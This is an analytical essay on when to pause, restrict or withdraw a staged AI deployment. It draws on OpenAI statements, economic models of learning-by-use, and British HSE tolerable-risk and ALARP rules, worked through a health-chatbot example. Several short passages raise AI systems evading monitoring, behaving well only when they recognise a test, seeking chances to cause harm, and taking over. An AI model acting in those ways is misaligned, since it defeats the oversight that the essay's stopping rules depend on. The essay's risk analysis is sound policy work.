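# How much harm to tolerate before pausing an AI deployment

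## Learning by deployment and the question of when to stop

Learning by deployment, which AI developers call iterative deployment, is the practice of releasing an AI system in stages, partly to find and correct failures that testing misses. A company might open a new model to a few hundred testers, then to paying customers, then to everyone, and adjust the model and its safeguards at each stage based on how people use it. The practice can harm people, because some failures reach them before anyone corrects the system. Deciding whether to release a system is separate from deciding how much of this harm to tolerate before halting it, narrowing its use or withdrawing it.

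### OpenAI's case for releasing in stages

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025, contrasts two paths to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can perform every cognitive task at least as well as a person. On the "discontinuous" path, AI systems solve toy problems until one of them suddenly transforms the world. The only way to prepare is to practice for that moment by treating today's systems with far more caution than their abilities seem to require. On the "continuous" path, the first AGI is one in a series of increasingly useful systems, and the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. OpenAI writes that it used to hold the discontinuous view and now holds the continuous one, on which deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

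OpenAI gives GPT-2, a language model whose full version it held back in 2019, as an example of its older, more cautious approach. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who took part in that release, rejects this account. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that Brundage says OpenAI released GPT-2 in increments and shared lessons at each step, which is fully consistent with iterative deployment. If he is right, holding a system back and learning from its release are parts of one policy, and a developer who sees AI development as continuous still has to decide when to hold back.

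The evidence that real use reveals what tests miss comes largely from OpenAI's own products. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) covers the two years after the company first gave outside developers access to its models. The company began with private betas, reviewed customers' proposed uses and capped how much they could generate. Its early safeguards concentrated on risks such as political disinformation and malware, but it then detected and stopped hundreds of actors attempting a much wider range of misuse, including spam for dubious medical products. The company also limited output length because past influence operations had relied on long texts, but a pilot study showed that the limit had little effect on policy violations. Both findings concern what people choose to do with a system, which laboratory tests do not measure directly. Tests can also miss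 how the system itself behaves. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) mentions a long-running model that the company paused after failures its evaluations had not captured.

These findings come from OpenAI, which makes money by releasing models, though they are somewhat more credible because they count against its own earlier forecasts and safeguards. They show that deployment reveals failures in the system people are using, but not how far the lessons carry over to the next one, so they support a narrower claim than the continuous view. OpenAI acknowledges that insights from earlier models or other training methods are "useful but not definitive" for future systems. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that the method works best when a developer deploys very often with minor changes between releases, and he doubted that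 OpenAI's releases would be that similar. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, expects "phase changes", points at which existing safeguards stop working just as failures become more dangerous. He still supports iterative deployment for present systems, provided developers use it partly to work out when to stop.

OpenAI has published little that anyone could apply in deciding when to pause a deployment. Its 2025 statement says that the risks of a model may become "unacceptable even relative to benefits" and lists possible responses: testing in secure settings, deploying into constrained environments, limiting access to trusted users, or releasing tools that the AI has developed instead of the AI itself. The statement doesn't specify what level of harm would trigger any of these responses, or a unit for measuring it. OpenAI's earlier *Planning for AGI and beyond*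 argues for releasing weaker versions first so that society does not have only "one shot to get it right". It also says that the balance between upsides and downsides "could shift" without specifying at what point, although it calls for public standards on when to "pull a model from production use".

OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* similarly states that no one should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to "robustly align and control them", which is a condition on release and gives no guidance on stopping. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei writes that nobody can reduce risks "to precisely zero" but that the right choices can make them "very small". None of these statements specifies, even roughly, how many injuries would halt a product.

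### Five things inside one question

Suppose a company releases a health-advice chatbot in stages, starting with 200,000 sessions a week, and occasionally a user follows bad advice and suffers a serious injury. The question "how much harm is too much?" then combines five separate issues.

| Term | Meaning | In the chatbot rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Harm measure | What the company counts, in what unit and over what exposure | Serious injuries per million sessions |
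| Tolerable-harm threshold | The level of the harm measure above which continued use is unacceptable | No more than five serious injuries per million sessions |
| Stopping rule | A procedure, fixed in advance, that links observations to a pause, a restriction or a withdrawal | Pause if the weekly count crosses this line |
| Trigger | The observation that sets the stopping rule off | A second serious injury within one week of 200,000 sessions |
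| Restart condition | What the company must show before the system returns to use | The repaired chatbot gives safe answers to the questions that led to the injuries, and to a fresh set of similar ones |

The threshold concerns the true rate of injury, but the people who apply the stopping rule see only injury counts, so they must work from observed harm rather than expected harm. Expected harm is the true rate multiplied by the exposure. At five injuries per million sessions, 200,000 sessions a week produce an average of one injury a week. Observed harm is the number of injuries in a particular week, which may be none, one or three.

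So a company can have a sensible threshold and still stop at the wrong time. Suppose the true rate is exactly five per million, which the threshold permits, and injuries occur independently. Chance alone then produces two or more injuries in about 26 weeks out of 100, triggering a pause each time. Pausing a system whose true harm rate is tolerable is a false alarm. If the true rate is instead ten per million, twice what the threshold permits, about 41 weeks in 100 will still bring at most one injury, and the chatbot will keep running. Continuing to use a system whose true harm rate is above the threshold is a missed harm. Using four-week totals would change how often both errors occur, even with the same threshold.

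Some triggers involve no injury, such as a failed test or a near miss in which a user notices a wrong dose before taking it. These triggers matter because injuries often come to light late. The detection delay is the time from a harm until someone learns of it and acts on it. If the chatbot has grown to two million sessions a week and injures ten people per million sessions, a three-week delay means sixty further injuries.

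Without a rule set in advance, a team will have to debate what counts as serious while reports come in, which will take time and happen under commercial pressure. OpenAI acknowledged in 2022 that it had taken longer to address some misuse where it had no clear policy.

The choice of harm measure largely determines which harms could trigger a pause, even before anyone picks a threshold. The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (European Commission, *Article 3*). The definition doesn't specify how many incidents would be too many, and its categories don't share a unit. For example, a threshold in injuries per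 million sessions would miss a chatbot that injures nobody but gives worse advice to one ethnic group than to another.

### Risk to one person and risk to everyone

In everyday speech, "risk" can mean a danger or the odds of it. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, separates the two in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001). It defines a hazard as a thing's inherent potential to cause harm, and a risk as the chance that the hazard will adversely affect someone or something of value in a specified way. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The chatbot's threshold counts a broken wrist and a permanent disability as one serious injury each, so under this definition two versions with the same injury rate could carry quite different risks.

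Individual risk is the yearly chance that one person who uses or encounters the system suffers a specified harm. Societal risk is the total harm across all such people, including the chance of many victims at once. If a chatbot causes five serious injuries per million sessions, a user who opens it 100 times a year faces an individual risk of 1 in 2,000 per year. A million such users can expect 500 serious injuries a year between them. If the service grows to ten million users, the individual risk stays the same, but the expected number of serious injuries rises to 5,000 a year. A threshold per million sessions does not reflect this increase, because the injury rate per session is unchanged.

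British regulators have considered both individual and societal risk for decades. In his 1986 report on the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of "individual and social risk", and this led to HSE (1988). By 2001 HSE was asking decision-makers to weigh individual risk together with "societal concerns", a broader term than societal risk that includes the political repercussions of an accident. *Understanding and responding to societal concerns* acknowledges that the term is "nebulous", but HSE gave several deaths in a single event as one concrete example.

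A faulty update to an AI system could give 500 people the same wrong dose on the same day, because all users rely on the same model. The total would be the same as for 500 injuries scattered over a year, but a weekly count would reveal the problem only after those people had been harmed.

### Why stopping is a different decision from releasing

A company that decides to act on harm from an AI system can pause, restrict or withdraw it. A pause halts use temporarily, while a withdrawal is meant to last. A restriction keeps the system running for fewer people or fewer purposes, for instance by blocking a chatbot from answering questions about doses. Under the EU's AI Act, "withdrawal" means preventing a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market, and "recall" means taking out of service or disabling a system that organisations already have. Withdrawing a chatbot from its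 users, in the ordinary sense, is therefore closer to a recall under the Act.

All of these measures require the developer to control the system. For this reason, thezvi argues that a developer can responsibly move faster with closed deployment, which leaves it better options when something goes wrong. A developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can stop offering the model but cannot switch off copies that others have downloaded.

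Before release, a developer relies on tests and forecasts, and nobody uses the system until the developer decides to release it. After release, evidence comes gradually from use, which continues by default. The AI Act recognises both situations. It defines testing in real-world conditions as temporary, and a testing plan describes the aims, population, time span and monitoring. It also defines post-market monitoring, in which providers review experience with systems already on sale to identify any need for immediate correction. Learning by deployment is meant to produce evidence, as a test is, but it has no set end date, so someone has to decide when to stop.

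This shifts the burden of proof. Brundage read OpenAI's 2025 statement as saying that "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before acting, and he called that a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI. His complaint was about caution in general, but it applies most strongly once a system is in use, because deployment then continues unless someone decides to stop it.

There are still reasons to ask for some evidence before stopping, because stopping can harm people who have come to depend on the service. Patients may rely on a chatbot to manage an illness, and a clinic may have cut the telephone line that the chatbot replaced. Estimating this harm requires a baseline, the level of harm that would occur without the system. Suppose that the chatbot causes five serious injuries per million sessions and prevents eight, by sending people to hospital who would otherwise have stayed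 at home. At two million sessions a week, a one-week pause would spare ten people a serious injury, but sixteen others would suffer one. HSE made the general point about workplace safety when it wrote of a balance between protective measures and the "benefits forgone" because of them. Injuries caused by a pause are harder to see, because hardly anyone will trace an injury to a chatbot that was switched off, whereas people injured by a running chatbot can complain to the company or sue it.

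A pause also stops the chatbot sessions that could show whether the repair worked. The restart condition therefore has to be based on either a limited return to use or tests, whose gaps were the reason for learning by deployment.

### What has to be settled

Someone has to decide what level of harm is tolerable, and for whom. Other industries have faced this question for longer and have produced figures for tolerable risk as well as principles, such as the British rule that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). It is unclear which of these figures an AI system should have to match, or whether its harm should instead be compared with the harm people would suffer without it.

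After choosing how much harm to tolerate, a deployer still has to decide when the evidence is strong enough to stop. Stopping at the first injury will produce many false alarms, while waiting for certainty will let harm accumulate, especially when detection is slow. No rule eliminates both errors, so the choice depends on how bad each would be.

Deciding when to stop is hardest when nobody can yet measure the harm. OpenAI wrote in 2022 that many aspects of the risks of language models "remain hard to measure and therefore hard to monitor". The chatbot's injuries are at least countable, and most are bounded harm, meaning harm that has a ceiling, that someone can repair or compensate, and that ends when the system stops. If a model helps someone prepare an attack he has not yet carried out, the weekly count does not rise, and switching the model off afterwards does not take back what he has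 learned.

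## The argument for accepting some harm in order to learn

Most companies release a product because they expect it to do more good than harm from the start. Learning by deployment can justify a bolder step: releasing a system that the developer expects to do more harm than good at first, because the lessons will be worth the price. The argument has five premises:

1. Some failures show only in real use.
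2. The harm they do is bounded.
3. Someone notices the harm in time.
4. Stopping the system ends the harm.
5. The lesson carries over to later, more capable systems.

The first four premises are enough if the aim is to repair the system already in use. OpenAI's continuous view also requires the fifth. Each premise is true of some AI harms and false of others, so a developer has to make the argument separately for each kind of harm.

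### Failures that only real use reveals

Laboratory tests work well when a product behaves the same way in the world as it did in the test. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, lists drugs, building codes and physical product safety as areas where screening in advance is common. AI is harder to screen when people change their behaviour in response to it. A test can show that a language model writes a passable school essay, but not whether pupils will lose the motivation to study, or whether personal tutoring from the same model will eventually make up for the loss.

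A company can learn from real use without releasing a model to the public. The long-running model that OpenAI paused in 2026 failed in unexpected ways while a limited group inside the company was using it. OpenAI then built new evaluations from those failures and added monitoring that follows a whole run of the model's actions. The first premise therefore supports the smallest release that would reveal the failure, which may be far smaller than the one a company would choose for commercial reasons.

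### Harms without a ceiling

A developer can cap some harms by limiting how many people use a system. If 1,000 people test a health-advice chatbot, its bad advice can injure at most 1,000 users. This limit does little to protect people who never use the system, because one tester who gets help making a dangerous pathogen could harm millions of others.

OpenAI describes AI risks as ranging from harm to one person to "irrecoverable loss of human thriving". Nobody could repair or compensate for the worst of these harms, so the argument for accepting some harm in order to learn cannot cover them all. Even a single death fails part of the test for bounded harm because it is irreversible, although a developer can still limit how many deaths a small release could cause.

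### Harms that nobody notices in time

A tutoring chatbot might do too much of its pupils' work and slowly weaken their writing. Pupils would like it, so nobody would complain, and the first clear evidence would come from an examination two years later. If the service started with 10,000 pupils and doubled every six months, it would have 160,000 by then. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for side effects of this kind, which become visible only after enough time has passed. Enrolling more pupils in the meantime would add to the harm without revealing it any sooner.

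Rare disasters are also hard to notice because there is nothing to see until the first one happens. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) study harms that are "lumpy and extreme", such as a market crash or an engineered pandemic. Each period without a disaster makes the developer slightly more confident that the technology is safe. In the worst case, the developer is always just confident enough to continue, while a regulator with the same beliefs would prefer to stop. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that taxes alone can then leave society with unlimited losses. They recommend a hard quota, which caps the scale of the technology however confident the developer becomes. The regulator may move the cap only when its own beliefs about safety change.

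Detecting harm also takes effort, and a firm may have little reason to try. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, model a firm that divides its resources between developing a product and investigating its harms. The regulator can investigate only once the product is on sale. If the regulator would allow a product whose harm is unknown, the firm doesn't investigate, because discovering the harm would only lead to a fine. If the regulator would ban it, evidence of the harm could avert the ban, but the firm still doesn't investigate, because under the rules that make the regulator's own choices efficient, the fine would take all the profit.

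The model concerns products that are difficult to modify, such as asbestos. A developer who can retrain a chatbot benefits from finding its faults early, so the incentive to look for them is probably stronger for AI than in the model. The incentive is weakest for harms like the weakened writing, because few customers would leave over them.

### Harms that continue after the system stops

The fourth premise fails when a developer publishes a model's weights, because it cannot recall other people's copies. OpenAI writes that a decision to share weights should account for how a malicious party could modify the model, including by further training. The harm may therefore come from versions the developer never tested. Learning about the harm still has some value, because software companies can fix the flaws that attackers are exploiting and the developer can keep the next model's weights private.

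A system that runs only on the developer's own computers can also become hard to stop. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, point out that a firm may deliberately make its actions costlier to undo so that a regulator will hesitate to order their reversal. They suggest that Facebook did something similar by integrating its platform with WhatsApp's, which made a break-up costlier. An AI company that builds its model into hospital record systems would make the model costlier to withdraw, whether or not it intended to. A regulator that allows a release because it can reverse the decision later therefore has to check that it still can.

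### Lessons that may not carry over

A model too weak to break into a computer network won't do so, whatever its inclinations. Its clean record is evidence of what it cannot do, and is very little evidence of how a more capable successor would use the ability to break in. OpenAI is itself cautious about applying earlier lessons to future systems, but that caution does not supply the missing evidence.

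The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit that warns of human extinction from advanced AI. Its *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* objects that OpenAI's plan relies on unproven assumptions, and says that OpenAI should take responsibility for proving them. MIRI also asks what OpenAI means by calling progress "continuous". The question matters because a model's test scores could rise smoothly while its behaviour changed suddenly, for example when it first became able to avoid monitoring.

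Others think MIRI is far too confident that things will go wrong. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes MIRI's core argument as the claim that nobody can predict what much more capable AI systems will do. The essay accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but rejects the claim that it is more than 98% likely. The good behaviour of present systems doesn't settle the dispute. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" but still maintains that alignment is hard and unsolved.

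A later discovery can also change what earlier evidence means, and Koh and Sanguanmoo's 2026 model allows for this. If developers found that a system behaves well mainly when it recognises a test, years of good test results would lose much of their value. Lessons about users probably carry over best, since spammers who misuse one model will try to misuse the next. Lessons about a system's own behaviour carry over less reliably, because the system changes from one model to the next.

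### When there is no second try

A common objection to learning by deployment is that the most important failure would leave nobody able to apply the lesson. People who make this objection say that developers must get AI alignment (giving an AI system the goals its makers intend) right on the "first critical try". Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, ties the phrase to the first moment, if it ever comes, when AI systems have a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning roughly that they could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. At that point the harm would have no limit and nobody could switch the system off, so two of the five premises would fail. OpenAI acknowledged these stakes in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, writing that it would operate "as if these risks are existential".

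Defenders of staged release reply that raising the stakes gradually is still much safer than taking one large step. They argue that developers will have tried many times to align weaker systems before any system could overpower humanity, and that each attempt is a chance to find mistakes. Suppose that a line of systems has a 20% chance of containing a dangerous defect, and that each of five earlier stages has a 50% chance of revealing a defect that is still undetected. The chance that a defective system reaches the final stage undetected is 20% divided by 32, or about 0.6%. A developer who went directly to the final stage would face the full 20%.

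The argument depends on whether a defect appears while the stakes are low. If it appears only above a certain level of ability, the first five stages will go well and the risk at the sixth will still be 20%. Small steps also protect better against random faults than against a system that is looking for an opportunity to cause harm. A developer might require each version to behave almost exactly like the last, but one small change in the wrong place could give such a system that opportunity.

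Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* takes a middle position, arguing that developers can catch and fix misalignment even if they cannot prevent it, much as bumpers along a bowling lane keep a badly aimed ball out of the gutter. The strategy is meant for early AGI systems and requires safeguards that still work on them.

The reply to the objection is right that many small steps are better than one large one, but it doesn't show that small steps are available or that the last step will resemble the earlier ones. The objection still allows learning from a chatbot's wrong doses, but it counts against treating a good record with bounded harms as permission to risk an unbounded one.

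### A two-period example

Suppose that a system is either safe or harmful, and nobody can tell which before release. In each period of use, a safe system yields a benefit of 10 and a harmful one a loss of 50. The chance that it is harmful is 20%. Deployed for one period, it is worth

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2,

so a developer who had only one period, and no use for what it taught, should not release it.

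Now add a second period. If the system is harmful, the developer detects this after the first period with probability q and stops, which makes the second period worth zero. Otherwise the system keeps running. The second period is then worth

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × (1 − q) × 50 = −2 + 10q,

and the two periods together are worth −4 + 10q. Deployment pays only if the chance of detection exceeds 40%.

| Chance of detecting a harmful system | Value if the developer can stop it | Value if nobody can stop it |
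|---|---|---|
| 0% | −4 | −4 |
| 20% | −2 | −4 |
| 40% | 0 | −4 |
| 70% | +3 | −4 |
| 100% | +6 | −4 |

The last column never changes, because in this example knowledge has no value if nobody can act on it. The same arithmetic applies to intermediate cases. If the developer detects 80% of harmful systems but stops only half of those it detects, the harm ends in 40% of cases and the deployment breaks even.

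Continuing a deployment requires a lower chance of detection than starting one. After a first period with no sign of harm, only the second period still matters, and continuing is worthwhile if the chance of detection exceeds 20%. A developer with a 30% chance of detection should not release the system, but if it has already done so and seen no harm, it should keep the system running.

False alarms raise the detection rate needed to justify deployment. If the monitoring also stops a safe system a quarter of the time, the developer loses 0.8 × 0.25 × 10 = 2 in expected benefits, and the chance of detecting a harmful system has to exceed 60%. Deciding whether to deploy at all therefore includes choosing a statistical threshold that balances false alarms against missed detections.

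A smaller first stage lowers the required chance of detecting harm if it reveals nearly as much as a full deployment would. With a tenth of the users, the loss in the first period falls from 2 to 0.2 and the required chance of detection from 40% to 22%, provided that those users reveal harm as reliably as the whole group would. If they reveal only a tenth as much, the advantage disappears.

Perfect detection does not make every deployment worthwhile either. If the chance that the system is harmful is 30% instead of 20%, the expected loss in the first period is 8 and the expected gain in the second is at most 7. The result therefore depends on a probability that the developer must estimate before any real use. The calculation also offsets one person's loss with another's gain, and it leaves out whether the people harmed in the first period consented or will be compensated.

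Ottaviani and Wickelgren analyse a general version of this problem, in which a regulator can learn an activity's effect only by allowing it, and reversing it is costly. They prove that the regulator should never block an activity with a positive expected value, and should block one with a negative expected value only if the cost of reversal exceeds a threshold. In the example, with perfect detection, that threshold is 30. It rises to 390 if the second period lasts ten times as long, because a safe system then has more time to produce benefits that offset the expected loss from the trial.

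### Testing, release and withdrawal in one model

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) combines testing, release and withdrawal in a single model. A product is either good or bad for society, and noisy evidence about which it is arrives over time. This evidence comes from tests that cost money until the product is released, and then from use, possibly at a different speed and without a direct cost. Someone who cared only about social welfare would keep testing while the probability that the product is good lay between two cut-offs, abandon the product below the lower one and release it above the upper one. They would withdraw a released product if bad news lowered that probability to a third cut-off.

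The third cut-off for stopping is a believed probability that the system is safe, not a count of injuries. In the two-period example, a system is worth running for one last period only if that probability exceeds five in six, because the possible loss of 50 is five times the possible gain of 10. When more periods lie ahead, it can be worth continuing at a somewhat lower probability, because withdrawing the system would cut off the evidence that its use provides. This lower threshold is the most precise form of the claim that learning justifies harm.

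A firm would not choose these cut-offs on its own. In the model it earns the same profit from a good product as from a bad one, so without regulation it would release immediately and never withdraw. Henry and colleagues compare three remedies:

- Liability makes the firm pay for as long as a bad product remains on sale.
- Withdrawal regulation orders the firm to stop once the evidence is bad enough.
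- Authorisation adds a requirement for approval before release.

Making the firm pay for all the harm its product causes produces the ideal result if the firm also captures all the benefits. If other people receive much of the benefit, full liability leads the firm to test too little and withdraw too early, because it bears the whole loss but only part of the gain. When the benefit to others is large enough, the best policy is to drop liability and set lenient standards for both approval and withdrawal. The three economists apply this to COVID-19 vaccines, for which governments sped up approval and protected manufacturers from legal claims.

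An AI developer could cite the result in favour of tolerating more harm, but it would have to show that it needs this leniency to keep testing. Leniency helps in the model because the firm would otherwise give up on testing a valuable product. The model also assumes much of what is in dispute about AI: that a bad product does harm at a constant rate, that evidence reaches the public, and that withdrawal ends the harm.

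### Why slower adoption can be best

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, drop the assumption that withdrawal always works. In their model, each of the economy's many sectors can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. After a disaster, some of the sectors that switched cannot switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest secondary schools as an example, because it may be impossible to remove language models from schools even after it becomes clear that the models harm learning.

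Society learns by waiting. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, and this happens at the same speed whether every sector has adopted the technology or none has. A sector should switch when its gain this year exceeds

The calculation multiplies the probability of a disaster by the yearly rate at which it would arrive, the chance of being unable to switch back, and the loss from being stuck.

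The first three figures in the paper's numerical example start at 20%, 5% and 50%. Multiplied together, they give a 0.5% chance that a sector that switches at the start will get stuck with a harmful technology in its first year. The estimated probability of a disaster falls from 20% to about 8% after twenty years without one, and to about 3% after forty. The best course is to switch the least dangerous sectors first and speed up as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology makes output grow 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if the difference is 1.8 points.

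Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons to adopt a technology more slowly when it is improving faster. Damage grows with the technology's abilities, so a faster-improving technology does more harm if it goes wrong. And when output is growing quickly, most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay gives up little. The result holds only when the damage from a disaster would be large. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement favours faster adoption.

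The figures of 40 and 60 years are illustrations, not forecasts. They assume that damage would be one to five times a sector's output and that the new technology is no better than the old one on the first day. The second assumption alone rules out immediate adoption. The more robust finding is that firms adopt too early when they bear only part of the damage, and may adopt in the wrong order if the most harmful uses are also the most profitable. One remedy in the paper is a regulatory sandbox, which lets low-damage sectors use the technology freely and bars the others until a set date. In practice this would be a restriction on use, and a regulator could impose it knowing only roughly where the damage would be greatest.

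### Why learning can favour faster adoption

In Gans's model, evidence of harm comes only from people using the technology. The chance of discovering harm equals the share of possible uses in which they have adopted it. Full adoption in the first period therefore always reveals a harmful technology, while adoption in a tenth of possible uses reveals it a tenth of the time.

When adoption is reversible, a planner may do best to adopt a technology fully even if it is expected to do net harm in the first period. The two-period example is a case of this model, with a benefit of 10, damage of 60 and equal weight on both periods. The planner accepts an expected loss of 2 in the first period for an expected gain of 8 in the second, a total expected gain of 6. Under these assumptions, the best choice is either full adoption or none, so the model supports rapid release but not the gradual release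 that AI developers describe. Gradual release needs another justification, such as that some harm is irreversible or that release to a small group of users reveals most of what release to a large group would.

When adoption is irreversible, gradual release is useful because only the uses already adopted are stuck with the technology if it proves harmful. In the example, with a 20% chance of harm, the best way to begin is to adopt 40% of uses, then the rest if no harm appears. This still loses 0.4 on average, so the planner should not begin. At a 17% chance of harm, the planner would still reject immediate full adoption, but adopting about half the uses first is worth roughly +1.8.

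Gans compares this with "lab learning", his term for Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that evidence arrives without any adoption. The table shows how learning changes first-period adoption, compared with a world in which nobody learns. An optimistic planner would adopt the technology even without learning more, and a pessimistic one would not.

| Source of evidence | Reversible adoption | Irreversible adoption |
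|---|---|---|
| Use of the technology | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for a pessimist who is not too pessimistic |
| Time or laboratory work alone | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

The two papers disagree mainly about whether society learns from use or from the passage of time. Acemoglu and Lensman assume the latter and defend this as a simplification, arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. They also concede that early adoption might teach society about misuse, which could justify experiments in a few sectors. Learning speeds up adoption for optimists and pessimists alike only when getting evidence requires using the technology and a planner can reverse its adoption. These two conditions are the first and fourth premises of the argument for accepting harm.

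The model in Gans is also favorable to rapid release because it contains no false alarms, so a sign of harm always means that the technology is harmful. The model implies that when adoption is reversible, safeguards that reduce the damage also reduce the value of finding out about it. A developer with better safeguards therefore has less reason to expose people to harm in order to learn.

### Speed limits

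Koh and Sanguanmoo combine both sources of evidence in *Technology Speed Limits*. In their model, a firm chooses the scale of a technology in each period and learns more as the scale increases and as time passes. The firm can't reduce the scale later, so expansion risks locking in a dangerous technology, while waiting delays the benefits of a good one. The firm gains more from success than society does, or suffers less from failure, and it may know things the regulator doesn't.

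Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit. In each period the regulator caps the firm's scale at what the regulator itself would choose on current evidence, and it neither taxes nor subsidises the firm below the cap. New evidence can change how fast the cap rises. The cap stops the firm from expanding too quickly. If the firm stays below the cap, it is probably acting on bad news, and society, which is less keen on expansion than the firm, would want the same restraint. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this policy gives the best guaranteed outcome whatever the firm may be learning and however strongly it favours expansion. When the technology has a finite number of possible levels, it is also the only such policy that a regulator would always want to keep following without having committed to it in advance.

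The guarantee concerns the worst case, so another policy might do better on average. It also assumes that the regulator can observe the scale of the technology and enforce the cap. Because the scale never falls in the model, the strictest thing a regulator can do is halt expansion. A developer could therefore use a speed limit to decide when to stop adding users, but not when to withdraw the system from existing users.

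The health-advice chatbot is close to the case in which learning favours faster adoption, because more sessions reveal injuries sooner and the company can switch the service off. With the tutoring chatbot, some pupils have to use it before anyone can learn its effects, but the evidence then comes only when they sit their examination. The sensible course is to enrol enough pupils to detect a decline in their writing and add no more until the results arrive.

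## Tolerable harm and the rule "as low as reasonably practicable"

The economic case for learning by deployment weighs expected losses against expected gains, so a large enough benefit could justify almost any harm. British safety regulation limits this trade-off. Above a certain level of risk, an activity normally has to stop or change, however useful it is. Below that level it may continue, but the ALARP rule requires whoever runs it to keep reducing the risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

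### Tolerable and acceptable risk

HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992), the regulator's guide for the general public, distinguishes acceptable risks from tolerable ones. An acceptable risk is one that people are prepared to take "pretty well as it is". A tolerable risk is one they live with to get a benefit, trusting that someone is controlling it properly. They keep it under review and reduce it further when they can, rather than treating it as negligible.

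Suppose a health-advice chatbot injures people at the same rate for two years. The company has nothing more to do if the risk is acceptable, but if the risk is merely tolerable, the company has to keep looking for ways to reduce it. Once a cheap fix becomes available, the old rate is no longer tolerable. HSE added in 2001 that "tolerable" describes the willingness of society as a whole, so some of the people exposed may still object.

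### From a mine roof to a general rule

The test for what is reasonably practicable comes from Edwards v National Coal Board (1949), in which the Court of Appeal had to decide whether the test required making the roof and sides of a mine road secure. According to HSE's guidance for its inspectors, Lord Justice Asquith held that a mine owner must weigh the risk against the "sacrifice" needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. The owner could leave out a precaution only by showing that the sacrifice was grossly disproportionate to the risk. Lord Justice Tucker said that cost should count for less as the risk rises.

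This test requires the owner to take a precaution even if it costs somewhat more than it is worth, and the owner has to prove that a precaution is unreasonable. For individual safeguards, this reverses the burden of proof that Brundage objected to in OpenAI's 2025 statement.

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", which HSE treats as the same test as ALARP. The test sets no upper limit on risk, so a very dangerous activity could pass it if every further precaution were extremely expensive. In its nuclear guide, HSE therefore first asked whether a risk is so great, or its outcome so unacceptable, that society must refuse it altogether. ALARP applies to risks that are neither that great nor too small to need further precautions. A public inquiry into a proposed reactor at Hinkley Point examined the guide closely and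 largely accepted it.

*Reducing risks, protecting people* extended the scheme beyond nuclear power in 2001. In it, HSE explained why it combined several principles. A fixed limit protects everyone equally, but regulators tend to base it on unrealistic worst cases. Comparing costs with benefits avoids the wasteful spending this causes, but doesn't limit the risk to any one person. Demanding the best available technology ignores cost, and would require furniture factories to be as clean as drug factories.

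### Three bands of risk

HSE divides risks into three bands, and gives the boundaries as a person's yearly chance of being killed.

| Band | Yearly risk of death | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | The activity must stop unless someone can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to keep it |
| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | The activity may continue if the risk is ALARP and under regular review |
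| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | The regulator usually asks for nothing more, but the duty to take reasonably practicable measures remains |

The limit for the public applies to people who have a risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society". It is ten times stricter than the limit for workers. HSE observed in its nuclear guide that people accept some risk for a personal benefit such as pay, but want the risks others impose on them to be very low.

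HSE calls these figures guidelines and says the upper limits "rarely bite". In British construction, for example, the actual death rate in 1999–2000 was about 1 in 21,000. Public concern often leads to action on risks well below the limits. After four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay in 1993, the government began licensing commercial providers of some adventure activities, even though the historical risk of death was low.

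HSE has a separate criterion for accidents that kill many people at once. It regards the risk of a single accident killing 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. A site can fail this criterion even when the risk to each individual is tolerable. For example, a chemical plant might have a 1 in 4,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 50 of its 1,000 neighbours. The average neighbour's annual risk would be 1 in 80,000, well inside the tolerable band, but the plant would fail the criterion for 50 deaths.

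The criterion comes from Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk from a group of industrial installations to be just tolerable after improvements. HSE says the criterion applies directly only to major industrial sites and may not suit burst dams or crushes in sports stadiums. It would be even harder to apply to a chatbot with users across the country.

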